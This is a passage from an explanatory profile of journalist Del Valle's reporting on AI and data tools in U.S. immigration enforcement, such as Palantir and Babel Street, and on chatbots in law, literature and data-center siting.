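A traveler's rights depend partly on which airport they use, so a win for Corcelius might not help people who land elsewhere. In 2024 a federal judge in New York ruled that CBP needs a warrant to search a phone, but the ruling covers only one district, which includes John F. Kennedy Airport. A federal appeals court had ruled the other way in 2021.

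### AI and data in immigration enforcement

Del Valle's clearest item on the government's use of AI is her March 2025 post about "Catch and Revoke," which relays an Axios story. Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students. Officials would also check internal databases for students arrested at pro-Palestinian demonstrations since October 2023. Del Valle added that Rubio had wanted to revoke protesters' visas since October 2023. Her post does not cover how the AI would decide that an account was suspicious, or how often it might be wrong. The check for arrests is an ordinary database search that could produce many of the names without AI.

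She did more of her own work on Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University student whom ICE arrested that month over his pro-Palestinian activism. She had already written a short post about him in spring 2024, when Columbia suspended him. He had a student visa then but was a permanent resident by the time of his arrest. Axios described "Catch and Revoke" as aimed at visa holders, so his case shows the government was willing to go further than the program.

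Her post on Palantir, from around the start of June 2025, also seems to summarize other reporting, since she wrote that the company was "reportedly" discussing new contracts. Palantir makes software that combines and analyzes data from different sources. She wrote that it had received more than $113 million in federal funds since Trump took office and was talking to the Social Security Administration and the Internal Revenue Service. Some employees worried about damage to the company's reputation. She was concerned that the administration could end up with a single database on nearly everyone in the country.

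Palantir's federal business soon grew. In September 2025, it won $128 million in new federal contracts, its largest monthly total on record, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). That figure counts new contracts, not money received, so it isn't directly comparable with Del Valle's. In May 2026, 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones* reported that a senior ICE official told a border security conference that Palantir's systems helped ICE find houses to raid and people to arrest more quickly.

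The conference was probably the Border Security Expo in Phoenix, which Del Valle attended that month. Her article about the expo, *The border is everywhere*, doesn't mention the list, but it is the best of her recent work on surveillance. She reported it from the expo floor, where 193 vendors were selling to DHS and police departments, and asked why the government needed more equipment for a border that hardly anyone was crossing. Agents made 8,268 apprehensions at the southwest border in March 2026, down from 137,473 two years earlier. She attributes the drop to policy, since most people who crossed under Biden had turned themselves in to ask for asylum, and Trump had all but ended asylum at the border.

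One vendor answered, "Welcome to government contracting." Rodney Scott, the head of CBP, explained on stage that agents question the people they catch at the border and can pass what they learn to ICE "within minutes". ICE then arrests people far from the border, so even a small number of crossings can supply leads.

Software helps with this, and Del Valle uses the example of Babel Street, a company that has received more than $21 million from DHS since 2015. Its Babel X platform searches more than 52 social media sites, works in over 200 languages and maps the connections between accounts. An agent with one person's phone number or Instagram name can use it to look for relatives and friends. Another of the company's tools tracks people's locations through code that Babel Street pays developers to put in their phone apps. Del Valle never calls either product AI. She mentions AI only in passing,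 when she describes a former Border Patrol agent selling AI software to his old employer, and she doesn't explain what the software does.

Federal agencies have to publish a list of their AI uses every year, and the DHS list includes ICE and CBP. Each entry gives a system's purpose and whether it is in use. The lists leave out national security systems, however, and don't show whom agents arrested with a tool's help, so reporters have to find that out in other ways. Del Valle's description of Babel X comes from an internal CBP document that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, obtained through a public records request.

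Two weeks after the expo article, she took a different view of how much the technology matters. In *Trump's mass deportations are only possible with racial profiling*, she concluded that ICE's surveillance tools were "apparently far less effective than racial profiling". The article is based on an investigation by The City, a New York nonprofit news organization, which found 430 street arrests in the New York area between October 2025 and mid-March 2026. Latinos made up 93 percent of those arrested but only 66 percent of the area's undocumented population. Agents looking for one man on Staten Island arrested three others.

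The evidence doesn't quite support that. The City found the arrests in court petitions for release, and people who file these petitions are probably more likely than others to have been arrested by mistake. When software leads agents to the right house, there may be no petition for a reporter to find. Agents can also use technology and profiling together, since the software may only get them to the right block.

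### AI outside the government

Del Valle's other AI articles cover how chatbots affect professions that depend on trust. *Why do lawyers keep using ChatGPT?*, from June 2025, is about a problem courts had faced for about two years. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

Del Valle's article *The literary world isn't prepared for AI*, published on May 22, 2026, covered a prizewinning short story in the magazine Granta that some readers thought a large language model had written. The foundation behind the prize said all the shortlisted writers had denied using AI to draft their stories. Granta asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whether the story was AI-generated. Del Valle objected that a chatbot is not a detector, and she ran the story herself through Pangram, a program built to detect AI-generated text,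 which rated it 100 percent AI-generated.

Pangram had given triads, or lists of three, as one of its reasons, and she uses those too, so she tested it on two unpublished excerpts from her forthcoming book and the first chapter of a colleague's novel. It rated all three texts human. This was a sensible check for false positives, though three texts are too few to show how often they occur.

Her other AI article that month, *Use this map to find the data centers in your backyard*, is an interview with Isabelle Reksopuro, a University of Washington student who built a map of data centers and the policies that govern them. Reksopuro thinks towns could bargain for job training or environmental monitoring if they heard about planned data centers earlier, though she does not oppose the centers themselves. One example is The Dalles, a small Oregon city where a Google campus uses about a third of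 the water supply.

Nothing by Del Valle on the alignment or catastrophic risks of advanced AI turned up in her ten articles from May and June 2026, in older pages from her Verge archive going back to spring 2024, or in a web search for her name.
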